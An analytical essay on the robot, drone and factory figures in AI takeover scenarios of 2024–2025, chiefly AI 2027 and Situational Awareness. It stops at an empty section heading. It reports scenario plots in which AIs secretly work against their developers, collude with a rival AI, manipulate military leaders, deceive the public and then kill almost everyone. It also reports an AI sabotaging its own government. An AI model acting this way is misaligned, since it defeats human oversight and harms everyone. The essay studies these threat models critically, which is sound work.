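# Robots, drones and automated factories in the AI takeover scenarios of 2024–2025

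## What the scenarios are and what to ask of their robot figures

A scenario forecast is a narrative that assigns dates to future events and that its authors offer as plausible or likely, usually as one path among many. In 2024 and 2025, several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) published forecasts in which AI systems come to direct drones, robots and automated factories. Some of these stories end in an AI takeover, meaning that AI systems gain control against human wishes and humans cannot reverse it. The AI that takes over is usually a superintelligence, much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. It starts out as software in data centres, which need people or machines to mine ore, mend power lines and replace worn-out chips. In many of the stories robots take over this work, and several authors give figures for these robots.

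The best-known example is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, wrote the content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to be more readable. Their stated goal is "predictive accuracy", and they call the story their best guess among many possible futures. It has a "race" ending, in which an AI kills almost everyone in 2030 after a large build-up of robots, and a "slowdown" ending, in which a small group of humans keeps control.

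### The other works

Leopold Aschenbrenner, also formerly of OpenAI, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024 about what he expected of the decade ahead. L Rudolf L's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, which came out in early 2025, first in three parts on the blog No Set Gauge, is a deliberately specific account of how things might go if current trends in AI continue. *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) describes a possible takeover in which an AI called U3 defeats humanity with a war and engineered diseases. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, includes a story about an AI named Sable to illustrate how humans could lose.

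Two more works followed in November 2025. *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (romeo, 2025) sets out the "mainline" expectation of a member of the AI 2027 team, who wrote it over three Sundays and posted it almost unedited to encourage others to do the same. *Android Dreams* (2025) predicts that AI-controlled robots will make up half of the world's GDP by 2045. Its writer draws on experience at Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot programme.

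On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project offers $2,500 for a high-quality alternative to its own scenario, and names Clymer's and L Rudolf L's stories as past examples that would qualify. The authors' purposes differ, though. A robot figure that turns out ten times too high is an error in a scenario meant to be accurate, but in one meant to show a possible route to takeover, it matters only if the route depends on it.

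### How a scenario differs from a probability and from fiction

A probability forecast states how likely a claim is to turn out true, such as a 50 per cent chance that superintelligence exists by the end of some year. With enough forecasts, anyone can check whether the things a forecaster rated at 50 per cent happened about half the time. A scenario does not give a probability for each step. Its writers choose one outcome at each point where events could go different ways, and continue from there. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* concedes that a scenario therefore does not show which parts its writers are sure of or which details the rest depends on. Notes and supplements can fix some of this.

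A scenario with many steps is unlikely to come true in full, even when each step is likely. If ten independent steps each have an 80 per cent chance, the full sequence has about an 11 per cent chance, and AI 2027 has far more than ten steps. In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun on jasmi.news, Kokotajlo called the probability of literally this scenario extremely small but said he expected broad similarities between the story and what happens.

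Scenario forecasters make a comparative claim. The AI 2027 team once ran a writing workshop whose instructions, reprinted by romeo, include the test that the writer should know of no similarly detailed story that seems more likely. A critic who finds the story far-fetched then has to propose a change that is just as specific and more plausible. This is a fairly low bar for a robot figure. A number passes if its author cannot think of a better one, which can happen because the author knows a lot about factories or because nobody involved knows much about them.

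The AI Futures Project explains that 2027 was its single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but its median estimates were somewhat later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast one, quicker than the team's central expectation but not something it felt safe ruling out.

Scenario planning is a different practice in which planners write several futures and ask how a given strategy would fare in each, as *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* describes. The method doesn't require anyone to believe that any one future is the most likely. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* is a set of such scenarios written for policymakers.

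In the interview, Kokotajlo said that most fiction exists to entertain or to prove a point, whereas he and his colleagues were trying to guess what would happen. In Reboot's *The Future Is Constructed, Not Predicted*, one of the speakers reads out a closing passage about rockets and settled planets and says that it sounds like science fiction. It does, but Alexander had rewritten the text several times to make it engaging, so the prose is poor evidence of how the authors arrived at the content.

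The size of the robot figures doesn't distinguish the two genres either. Business Day's *Dateline* (2025) is a mock news report from January 2036, labelled fictitious by its publisher, in which the world is about to build more than 10 million humanoid robots in a year. AI 2027 gives a similar figure for the end of 2028, a million new robots a month, or 12 million a year, though it counts robots of many kinds. Only AI 2027 puts its figure forward in earnest, so it is fair to ask where that figure came from.

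### Rates, stocks and doubling times

A production rate is the number of machines built per month or year, and a stock is the number in existence at a given date. A doubling time is how long a stock, a production rate or an economy takes to double, and it matters which of the three a writer means.

Suppose a country owns 1 million robots and builds 100,000 a month, and no robot ever wears out. If the factories never expand, the stock takes ten months to double and another twenty to double again. After two years it is 3.4 million. If instead the production rate doubles every six months, from 100,000 a month to 200,000, then 400,000, then 800,000, the stock after two years is 10 million. Both cases start with the same stock and output, so a reader who knew only that the country has a million robots could not tell which case applied.

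The phrase "a million robots" is used loosely in this way. *Are humanoid robots creepy?* (Cone and McLoughlin, 2025) reports that Elon Musk's pay deal at Tesla pays out in full only once the company sells a million humanoid robots. That figure is a running total for one kind of robot from one company, whereas the million in AI 2027 is a monthly production rate that covers a variety of robots.

The number of robots and their doubling time together give a production rate. Late in one branch of *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a Chinese superintelligence takes charge of nearly a billion robots and doubles their number in about a month. That means building close to a billion robots in the first month, roughly a thousand times the monthly output in AI 2027. The two scenarios' figures of a million and a billion are not directly comparable, because the first is a monthly rate in 2028 and the second is a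 stock in 2035.

How fast a robot industry spreads depends heavily on its doubling time. In the comments on *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, a reader checked the story's claim that a robot industry on Mars would cover the planet by 2055. Mars has a surface of about 55 million square miles. Equipment that covers one square mile would cover about 34 million after 25 doublings, and one more doubling would cover the rest. At a year per doubling, this takes about a quarter of a century, which agrees with the story. At a week per doubling, which the reader thought possible for technology closer to physical limits, it takes half a year.

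Robot figures also depend on the kind of machine counted. "Robot" here means any machine that does physical work under computer control, including humanoids, factory arms, self-driving excavators and drones. A million insect-sized drones at one gram each weigh one tonne, while a million humanoids at 60 kilograms each weigh 60,000 tonnes and need hands and much larger motors and batteries. Anyone comparing scenarios has to say which kinds each author counts, but sometimes the author doesn't specify. *Android Dreams* gives its headline prediction as a share of GDP, which no one can convert into a number of robots without knowing what each robot earns.

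### Questions for each scenario

Five questions make the figures comparable: how many machines are there, what kind are they, who builds them, how fast are they built, and what do they do at the end of the scenario?

The scenarios differ in how the robots get built. In AI 2027, human workers build many of the new factories, with a superintelligence instructing them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. In the *2032* story, most of the robots already exist when the superintelligence arrives, because China has spent years building up its robot industry. The AI Futures Project's figure therefore depends on what a superintelligence could do quickly with existing industry, while romeo's depends more on how robot manufacturing grows before a superintelligence exists.

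The speed of a robot build-up is best measured from the arrival of superintelligence rather than by calendar date. In the race ending of AI 2027, superintelligence arrives in December 2027 and output reaches a million robots a month by the end of 2028, so the build-up takes about a year. If superintelligence arrived in 2033 instead, output would reach that level later, but the claim that the build-up takes about a year would be no more or less plausible.

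How much the other answers matter depends on what the robots do in the ending. They might fight, or they might keep the AI running afterwards. The second job requires self-sufficiency, the point at which AI systems could maintain and extend their own hardware and power supply without humans. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, writes that a misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030, once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them. The AI Futures Project's *Summary* puts the attack after "a sufficient number of robots" exists but gives no figure. The ending depends on that unstated number, not on the story's famous figure of a million robots a month. An AI could also reach its goal with few robots if it kept human helpers. Clymer's U3 recruits human collaborators and works from hidden industrial bases.

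### Three grades of support

A figure is *derived* if its author states the inputs and the steps, so a reader can recalculate it with other inputs. It is *anchored* if the author cites a past event, such as a wartime conversion of factories, and argues that the new case resembles it. It is *asserted* if the author gives the number without explaining how they got it.

One scenario can contain figures of more than one grade. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, losses to cybercrime reach $100 billion in 2028, and romeo shows the calculation, which starts from the FBI's figure of $16 billion for 2024 and assumes growth of 60 per cent a year. The robot subplot has no comparable calculation and was, in romeo's words, "mostly based on vibes" from a hypothesis that realistic video generation would set off a boom in robotics.

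The cybercrime calculation also shows how little a derivation may prove. Its arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on a growth rate of 60 per cent a year, which romeo chose without defending it. The FBI had reported growth of 33 per cent in the latest year, and at that rate the 2028 losses would be about $50 billion, half as much. Analogies have a similar weakness. The AI Futures Project compares its robot build-up with the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. The strength of that comparison depends on whether car factories could make robots that do not yet exist as easily as they made tanks.

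Research effort can also be uneven within a scenario. SHRM, the American human-resources association, lists five forecasts published alongside AI 2027, on compute, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security, but none of them is about robots. The reasoning on robots is in a short box within the scenario, and it concerns a stage of the story in which the AI Futures Project has limited confidence. The group says it starts its tabletop exercise in April 2027 of the story because this is the last period that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. In the story, mass production of robots comes more than a year after that.

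An asserted figure may still be right, because the grade reflects only what a reader can check, and an experienced forecaster may know more than he writes down. In 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario that he wrote with much less research than AI 2027. His team says it anticipated chain-of-thought reasoning, sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Alexander also notes that the export controls came in 2022 rather than 2024, and that a predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda did not appear. When Sun asked why so much of the scenario held up, Kokotajlo said that he had followed the field for years with forecasting in mind and knew the relevant trends. That is a good reason to take his guesses about AI seriously, but a weaker one for his guesses about factories, where he claimed no such practice.

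## Situational Awareness: robot industry and drones in a national race

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* came out ten months before AI 2027 and describes a similar build-up. AI systems become superintelligent and work out how to make capable robots, robots replace factory workers, and the factories produce weapons in enormous numbers. But in Aschenbrenner's version, a government usually controls the weapons. He wants the United States and its allies to reach superintelligence before China does, and he writes about drones mostly in terms of what one state could do to another.

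The series is an argument rather than a story, but it gives dates. In *IV. The Project*, a later chapter, Aschenbrenner expects an "intelligence explosion" to be under way by 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence to exist by 2030. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do AI research and improve much faster than they did when people did it.

### Factories without workers

AI research happens on computers, so the intelligence explosion doesn't need robots, which come afterwards. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner describes how factories would be automated in stages. People run them at first, then AI systems give the instructions while people do the physical work, and soon after that robots do everything. He doesn't say how long each stage lasts.

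Aschenbrenner expects the change to be fairly quick because he thinks robot hardware is nearly good enough and the main thing missing is software. Language models learned from the text of the internet, but no comparable collection of robot movements exists, so engineers have to rely on simulation and other substitutes. If they haven't succeeded by the time AI reaches human level, he argues, hundreds of millions of AI researchers will finish the job. He says he used to sympathise with the view that robotics would hold everything back, but he now expects "a few years of delay" at most. In that time, the remaining software problems have to be solved, robots have to be tested in the physical world, and the first robots have to be produced before robots can build factories themselves. He doesn't say how many robots that would take.

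In a footnote, Aschenbrenner explains why robots would speed up growth. A country that keeps building factories today runs short of people to work in them, so each new factory adds less than the one before. Robots would remove this limit because factories could make their own workers. He calls the result an industrial explosion and pictures self-replicating robot factories "quickly covering all of the Nevada desert".

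Aschenbrenner says the economy could grow by 30 per cent a year or more, and "quite possibly multiple doublings a year". At 30 per cent a year, an economy doubles in about 2.6 years. After a decade it is 14 times as large, compared with about a million times at two doublings a year. The image of factories filling Nevada fits only the faster rate. Nevada covers about 110,000 square miles, so factories that start on one square mile need about 17 doublings to fill it, which takes 44 years at 30 per cent a year and eight and a half years at two doublings a year. Robot factories could grow faster than the economy around them, but Aschenbrenner gives no separate rate for them.

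Aschenbrenner says that these rates follow fairly straightforwardly from economists' models of growth and links to some, but he doesn't set out their inputs. He also reproduces a table, based on work by the economist Robin Hanson, in which the doubling time of the world economy falls from 230,000 years in the age of hunting to 860 with farming, 58 with science and commerce, and 15 with industry. He puts question marks for superintelligence, which is sensible because the earlier shifts sped up growth by very different factors, of about 270, 15 and 4. Another shift as large as the most recent one would cut the doubling time to about four years, while one as large as the shift to farming would cut it to about three weeks. The table is good evidence that growth can change pace, but not that it will reach any particular rate, so the 30 per cent figure remains an assertion, though the models he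 links to might support it.

Aschenbrenner offers no calculation for robots like the one he gives elsewhere in the chapter for how many AI researchers could run at once. There he assumes tens of millions of chips at a dollar an hour each and uses the price of an existing model to convert this into about a trillion tokens (fragments of words) an hour. He supposes that a person thinks at about 6,000 tokens an hour, so the chips could run about 200 million human-equivalents, or 100 million if half the chips go to experiments.

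### The Gulf War and the size of a decisive lead

Aschenbrenner's main military comparison, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly matched the American-led coalition in troops and tanks, and had plenty of time to prepare its defenses. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, such as guided munitions, better sensors and better tank sights.

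Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the technological lead in the Gulf War. He claims that superintelligence would fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per calendar year, a lead of two or three years becomes a lead of 20 or 30, which matches the Gulf War. A one-year lead becomes only about ten, and the war is no evidence that ten would be enough. The Gulf War supports the claim that a 20-year lead can win a war, but he only asserts the rate at which a lead in AI turns into a lead in weapons.

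In the same chapter Aschenbrenner suggests that a lead of a few months might be enough, even without an industrial explosion. One side might still have roughly human-level AI when the other already had something far smarter. The stronger side could then shut down enemy forces by hacking, threaten every enemy leader with a fairly small drone swarm, or develop new bioweapons.

The chapter also contains most of the military machines in the series:

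| Machine | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Drones of no stated kind | Billions | Outproducing a rival |
| Missile interceptors | Millions; elsewhere, thousands for each enemy missile | Missile defence |
| Mouse-sized drones | Millions or billions | Finding and sabotaging nuclear forces |
| Mosquito-sized drones carrying poison | Enough to kill everyone in a country | Mass killing |
| Robot police | Millions | Keeping a dictator in power |

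Aschenbrenner gives no date, production rate or number of factories for any of these figures, and "millions or billions" spans a factor of a thousand. He asserts all the numbers and seems to mean them as illustrations. They are consistent in one respect, since thousands of interceptors for each missile in an arsenal of a thousand comes to millions of interceptors.

The drones might not need much material. A mouse weighs about 20 grams, so a billion mouse-sized drones would weigh 20,000 tonnes, about as much as 13,000 cars. It would be harder to give each one a battery, motors, sensors and a processor, and to get it to a missile base unnoticed, which Aschenbrenner leaves to future "advances in stealth".

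### From better designs to more weapons

Put together from the two chapters, the argument runs as follows:

1. One state gets superintelligence months or years before its rivals.
2. Its AI researchers do decades of weapons research in a few years.
3. They also solve robotics, so factories can multiply without more workers.
4. The state ends up with better weapons than its rivals and far more of them.
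5. It can then defeat them without serious losses, even if they have nuclear weapons.

The argument is weakest on how the state gets from designing the weapons to having them in large numbers. The coalition's guided bombs and tank sights were already with trained crews when the ground war began, so we can't learn from the Gulf War how long it takes to equip an army with new weapons. James Pethokoukis uses a more recent American strike on Iran, during which Iran's fighters did not fly, to suggest how wide a gap AI might open, but those American forces also existed before the fighting.

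Suppose, using Aschenbrenner's growth rates, that two countries start with equal economies and robots let one grow at 30 per cent a year while the other grows at 3 per cent. After one year the leader's economy is about a quarter larger, and after three years it is twice as large. If the second country then gets superintelligence and robots too, it grows just as fast, and the leader's economy stays twice as large. Twice the output helps a great deal in a war, but it falls far short of the total dominance that Aschenbrenner describes. He allows up to a decade for the economic gap to become overwhelming, and the leader may spend the first few years getting the robots to work.

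If a lead of one to three years is decisive, the reason must be mainly better weapons or better hacking, unless output doubles several times a year. At two doublings a year, a three-year lead would give the leader nearly 60 times the rival's output. The claim about billions of drones therefore depends on which of the two growth rates in Situational Awareness is right, and the essay doesn't choose between them.

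A government could increase its supply of weapons faster than its economy grows by taking over existing factories, as Kokotajlo and his colleagues imagine for robots. Aschenbrenner describes nothing similar for drones. When he writes about putting the American economy on a wartime footing, he is referring to computer chips.

The country with the best AI is not necessarily the best at building things. Aschenbrenner notes that over the previous decade China added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and he thinks it might outbuild the United States on the largest AI data centres. He doesn't apply this to drones, but it seems to matter at least as much there, because a Chinese superintelligence that arrived a year after an American one might have more factories to work with.

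Aschenbrenner's timeline is also tight. In the chapter on the government project, he writes that the entire American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s and will need to be completely replaced. If superintelligence arrives in 2030 and robots take a few more years, human workers would have to build most of the early replacements. In Lawfare, Trent Kannegieter (2024) questions the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's claim that human-level AI could arrive as soon as 2027, and a later arrival would also delay the arsenal's obsolescence.

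The most direct reply on robotics appeared in the magazine Nautilus. Its writer agrees that AI will soon outsmart humans but asks what the robot factories would be made of. The plan looks circular if robots have to mine and transport the materials, since those robots come from factories that need the same materials. This doesn't rule the plan out, because mines and factories already exist and Aschenbrenner has people doing the physical work at first. The writer's stronger point is that nobody can ramp up one advanced product without ramping up every component that goes into it, so growth depends on the slowest supplier. The writer concludes that the robot revolution will take "decades at best", citing the years that CERN, the European physics laboratory, spent just planning its next collider. But a peacetime physics project is a poor guide to what a government would do in an arms race, and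 the estimate of decades is as much an assertion as Aschenbrenner's estimate of a few years.

Gas turbines are a more useful test. Aschenbrenner argued that natural gas could power the largest AI data centres, and Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* finds that developers did turn to gas, with more than 250 gigawatts of new American capacity planned. But waiting times for the largest turbines reached six years, and manufacturers had sold their output through 2027. Demand rose very quickly and buyers had plenty of money, but a shortage of one component still delayed them. A superintelligence might find ways to make more turbines or do without them, but it would have to do the same for every scarce part in a robot or drone.

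Aschenbrenner accepts that regulation and public resistance could slow the robot factories, but replies that military competition might force governments to remove these barriers. This answers concerns about permits better than concerns about suppliers. He also seems to recognise that hardware would lag behind AI. In a footnote on first strikes, he predicts a strong incentive to disable an enemy's AI data centres before the enemy can build drone swarms or missile defences. A rival that is behind in AI would therefore have a reason to attack and some time to do it. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related objection that writing about AI as a national security matter makes the dangerous race more likely. This may well be right, but it is a separate question from how fast anyone could build the drones.

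### If the machines stop obeying

Aschenbrenner spent a year at OpenAI working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. In *IIIc. Superalignment* he calls this an unsolved problem, but says misalignment, where a superintelligence pursues goals its makers didn't intend, is "probably not the biggest AI risk". He worries more about new weapons of mass destruction, destructive wars and permanent dictatorships.

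Robots could make a dictator's rule more secure by replacing people who might refuse orders. A dictator with a perfectly obedient robot army and police force would no longer have to fear a coup or a popular revolt. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) develops the same concern and adds that the leaders of AI projects could build military robots secretly loyal to them. For this purpose, a ruler would need roughly enough robots to do the work of the existing army and police, far fewer than billions.

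Aschenbrenner is much less specific about an AI takeover. The failures he lists range from a drone swarm overstepping its rules of engagement to the extreme case of a "robot rebellion". He expects armed forces to adopt AI within a few years of superintelligence, because any that refused would be defeated by those using it. An AI that turned on its makers would then already be running their military, so it wouldn't have to build its own. He doesn't say when such a rebellion might happen, how many robots it would involve or how it would unfold.

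Aschenbrenner doesn't think robots are essential to seizing power. He writes that without them, superintelligences could still hack military systems, win over generals and pay a person to make a pathogen. He compares this to Hernán Cortés's conquest of the Aztec empire, which had several million people, with about 500 Spaniards. He is discussing what whoever controls the superintelligence could do, but an AI acting for itself would have the same abilities.

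To reduce the danger, Aschenbrenner would keep superintelligences out of the field for as long as possible. The superintelligences would invent weapons in an isolated setting, and the armed forces would deploy only more limited autonomous weapons, which people would have better reason to trust. He expects circumstances to force governments to go further fairly quickly.

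## AI 2027: the robots and drones in its two endings

The American and Chinese governments in AI 2027 use their most advanced AI in the field, whereas Aschenbrenner would like to keep such AI out of it. In both endings they put it to work on weapons within months, and it directs the building of factories whose machines help build more factories.

The two endings are the same until October 2027. By then the fictional American company OpenBrain leaves most of its research to an AI named Agent-4, and its Chinese rival DeepCent is two months behind. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is secretly working against them, and a committee of executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using it. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. In the slowdown ending, the company returns to a less capable AI whose reasoning people can read, and builds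 later AIs from that one.

The AI Futures Project wrote the race ending first, choosing what seemed most plausible at each step. It then wrote the slowdown ending to show the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. It doesn't recommend either ending as a plan. The group says that from October 2027 onwards it is guessing at the strategy of AIs that outclass the best humans in most fields, and it compares this to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

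| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Special economic zones | From mid-2028 | Announced in February 2028, running by May |
| A million robots a month | End of 2028 | Projected for mid-2028 |
| New weapons | Swarms of tiny drones in 2029 | Drones and missiles by May 2028 |
| Treaty between the United States and China | 2029 | July 2028 |
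| Last use of drones against people | Killing survivors in mid-2030 | A coup in China around 2030 |

### The race ending

Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, and secretly gives it the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. By December 2027, cabinet members and military leaders are consulting Agent-5. According to the story, this is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of keeping control. Agent-5 could already attempt a coup, but people might still switch it off. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a footnote that Agent-5 cares more about certainty than speed, and that humans still lead in physical capabilities and access to nuclear weapons. It therefore gains power through ordinary politics first.

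In mid-2028 Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is using DeepCent's AI to build drones, robots, hypersonic missiles and interceptors, and to prepare a nuclear first strike. It promises to supply weapons that can resist all of this within a few months. DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, makes the same argument about the United States in Beijing. The two AIs have already agreed to support each other against the humans, so each country's fear of the other helps both AIs. American commanders are uneasy about taking people out of the loop, but they agree to it.

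Agent-5 needs little persuasive skill to win over commanders who already believe they are in an arms race. The AI Futures Project says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

Both countries then set up networks of special economic zones (SEZs), where the government waives ordinary regulation and an AI acts as central planner. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for shares in the companies and very high pay, and they build the factories. Agent-5 directs them in every detail, since its designs are generations ahead of anything they have worked on. As robots come off the production lines, they help build newer factories. AI 2027 doesn't specify when robots start doing most of the work, but by late 2029 few people have anything left to sell to the robot economy. One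 remaining trade is finding disused equipment and taking it to collection sites for scrap.

Some of the new factories make consumer goods and some make weapons, but most of the capacity goes into building more capacity. By the end of 2028, according to the story, "they are producing a million new robots per month". "They" could mean the American zones alone or the zones of both countries, in which case the American figure might be half that.

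In 2029 both countries have swarms of insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers before anyone notices them, and flocks of bird-sized drones that hunt the insects. They also have new intercontinental missiles that are harder to intercept, and new interceptors to stop them. A footnote by Kokotajlo and Lifland adds five more ideas, in a list they call very incomplete:

- undersea drones that find and follow enemy nuclear submarines, ready to attack them all at once so that the enemy can't retaliate ("perhaps a few thousand")
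- small kamikaze drones that a few spies could smuggle into a country in large numbers and launch in swarms at data centres and military bases from a few kilometres away
- an AI that analyses military intelligence
- an AI that commands forces
- an AI that spies and catches spies.

Only the first two are machines, and AI 2027 gives a number only for the undersea drones, 3,000. That number is plausible. Against a country with 20 nuclear submarines, it would allow 150 drones for each, which leaves plenty for searching the ocean and replacing losses. Factories making a million machines a month would turn out 3,000 in a little over two hours, although an undersea drone that can keep up with a submarine would take far more work to build than the average robot.

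The kamikaze drones resemble the first-person-view drones that pilots steer by video link, but they don't need a signal, so an enemy couldn't stop them by jamming it. They need to cross a border unnoticed, which means smuggling might limit their number more than manufacturing would.

The two countries never use these weapons in a war against each other. In 2029 the AIs broker a peace treaty, under which both governments replace their AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1. The public believes that Consensus-1 serves humanity, but it serves a compromise between the goals of the two AIs that designed it. By the end of the year the zones are overcrowded, and governments around the world allow new ones. The "armies of drones" that pour out of them are industrial machines, sent to speed up the manufacturing needed for space travel.

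By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 gets permission to expand into areas where people live, and for about three months it builds around the people, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it decides that people are too much of an obstacle. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread silently until almost everyone is infected, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours. Drones kill the few survivors, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines, and robots scan the brains of the dead.

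AI 2027 doesn't describe these last drones or say how many there are. They might be developed from the 2029 weapons, and the undersea drones would suit the submarines, but the story doesn't say so.

### The slowdown ending

In this version, OpenBrain gives up its lead to build safer AIs. It regains some of it when the President shuts down the rival American projects and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. By February 2028 it has Safer-3, which is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. Safer-3 sets out three strategies: hold back, race hard, or make a deal with China. The President chooses to race.

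Both countries announce special economic zones (SEZs) that month. The AIs design new robots very quickly, but people still have to buy and assemble equipment, and the robots still have to be made and shipped. OpenBrain starts buying and converting car plants. The company is worth $10 trillion, so 0.1% of its shares would buy $10 billion worth of factories, and the plants' owners are eager to work with it anyway. AI 2027 says output is "projected to reach a million units a month by mid-year", a figure based on American car production, but it doesn't say whether the factories meet the projection.

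The robot designers also have a head start. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that by 2027 several companies, such as Tesla, have already produced large fleets of robots and the factories to make them. The fleets supply data on how robots behave in the real world, which the AIs combine with excellent simulations. Without those fleets, the AIs would have to gather more of this data in early 2028, and the projected dates would probably be later.

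The zones are running by May. An AI phones every supplier, and others watch each worker through cameras and explain exactly how to install each part. In June, factories around the world are still adding shifts of human workers. The new robots match or exceed human dexterity in most kinds of movement, and one can walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, a test Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed. There aren't enough robots to take everyone's job, and the Pentagon gets them first.

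Many of the machines are drones and missiles "of many shapes and sizes". The story describes the robot army as much smaller than human armies but far more advanced. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active duty and China about 2 million, so "much smaller" suggests at most a few hundred thousand machines in May 2028. The comparison is rough because one missile doesn't do the same job as one soldier.

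Large AIs in data centres control the robots over the internet. When a robot loses its connection, it relies on a smaller AI in its body that can handle most simple jobs. In a war, an enemy could make the robots much less capable by cutting their connections.

The war doesn't happen in this ending either. In July, DeepCent-2 secretly offers a deal to Safer-4, OpenBrain's new superintelligence. DeepCent-2 admits it doesn't care about China and would betray the country for resources in space. The two AIs agree on a treaty that both governments welcome, with a side agreement that only Washington hears about. The arms build-up slows, but the number of robots and factories keeps growing, and robots become commonplace in 2029.

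Around 2030, large pro-democracy protests break out in China, and the government's own AI systems, including DeepCent-2, sabotage its attempts to suppress them. A "bloodless, and drone-assisted coup" follows, and then elections. The superintelligences had been planning the coup for years. AI 2027 doesn't specify how many drones take part or what they do, though in a bloodless coup they presumably watch, block or threaten people. DeepCent-2's sabotage probably matters more than the drones, since a government that can't rely on its own security systems is easy to overthrow.

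OpenBrain gets superintelligence four months later in the slowdown ending than in the race ending, yet robot production is due to reach a million a month about half a year sooner. This is because the build-up starts earlier. In the slowdown ending, the government approves it in February, before superintelligence exists, while in the race ending Agent-5 spends the first half of 2028 gaining trust. Counting from the first special economic zones, the build-up takes about four or five months in one ending and about six in the other. Counting from superintelligence, it takes a year in the race ending and about two months in the slowdown ending. AI 2027 seems to assume that an AI somewhat short of superintelligence could start the job, in which case political approval affects the date more than the last few months of AI progress.

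### What the million a month includes

In the slowdown ending, the million robots include general-purpose humanoids, autonomous vehicles and specialised assembly-line equipment. Most work in factories and on building sites. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland say that many of them can't move around and are really new kinds of machine tools, such as a printer that makes tiny metal objects far more precisely than today's printers can.

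AI 2027's figure of a million robots a month is total output, not a count of humanoid soldiers. The story gives neither the share that goes to the armed forces nor the size of any drone force. The text is compatible with a military share of a tenth, which would be 100,000 machines a month, or a hundredth, which would be 10,000.

The race ending also doesn't say how many robots exist at the time of the killing, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. If output climbs steadily from nothing in mid-2028 to a million a month at the end of the year, the factories will have made about 3 million robots by then. AI 2027 says the zones' economy would double in about a year on its own and faster with trade. If robot output then grows at the same pace, the total reaches about 35 million by mid-2030 with a doubling time of one year, or about 65 million with a doubling time of six months. Either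 total is less than one robot for every hundred people.

The higher total also seems small for an economy that has filled large parts of the ocean, because it comes to about one robot for every five or six square kilometres of sea. Floating factories and solar panels could take up most of the space, or growth could be much faster by 2030 than in 2028. Either way, the figure of a million robots a month describes an early stage of the build-up, and AI 2027 doesn't give the number of robots at the time of the killing.

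### Max Harms on the years from 2028

Max Harms works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. His *Thoughts on AI 2027*, part of a MIRI series in which authors speak only for themselves, goes through the scenario period by period. He expects events to follow the same broad course a little more slowly, and he finds the race ending far more believable than the slowdown. He thinks a country that paused its AI work would fall behind, and that both sides would probably cheat on a treaty by continuing research in secret.

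Several of his objections would make robots arrive sooner or matter less. He doesn't understand why AI 2027 treats lethal mosquito-sized drones as so hard to make, since its AIs are already superintelligent in 2028 and the drones appear only in 2029. He also wonders whether special economic zones would be necessary, since a superintelligence might simply persuade people to let it build wherever it liked. He gives no engineering argument about the drones, so his remark shows only that another informed reader would have picked an earlier date.

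Harms doubts that the AI would need a biological weapon. He expects it to replace people with more efficient tools and breed the remaining humans into something like pets, or to tell people to kill themselves and use ordinary robots on them "when necessary". Robots would then do more of the killing than in AI 2027, where disease does most of it. But an AI that can persuade people to kill themselves wouldn't need many robots, and Harms doesn't estimate how many it would use.

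His most detailed objection is to the humanoids. He argues that a superintelligence designing machines from scratch would have little reason to copy the human body, because the world already has billions of human-shaped workers who can follow instructions. He suggests smaller bodies with long arms, or four-legged robots with wheels for feet, and expects humanoids to be a minority built for special purposes.

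In a comment on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Thoughts on AI 2027*, one of the scenario's authors agreed that the story should have put less emphasis on humanoids. He said he had tried to make clear that the robots also included machine tools, vehicles and other designs. But he still expected humanoids to be somewhat important. He argued that humanoids controlled by a superintelligence would be better workers than people, even people managed by one, and that they could switch between many tasks and look after themselves. He thought a manufacturer that could mass-produce only a few designs at first should probably start with humanoids, because they are so flexible, and add specialised machines later.

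The mix of machines in the million made each month could therefore change considerably during the build-up. This affects how hard the figure is to reach, because making humanoids with working hands is a different task for a car plant from making driverless vehicles or machine tools.

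## AI 2027: how the million robots a month was reached

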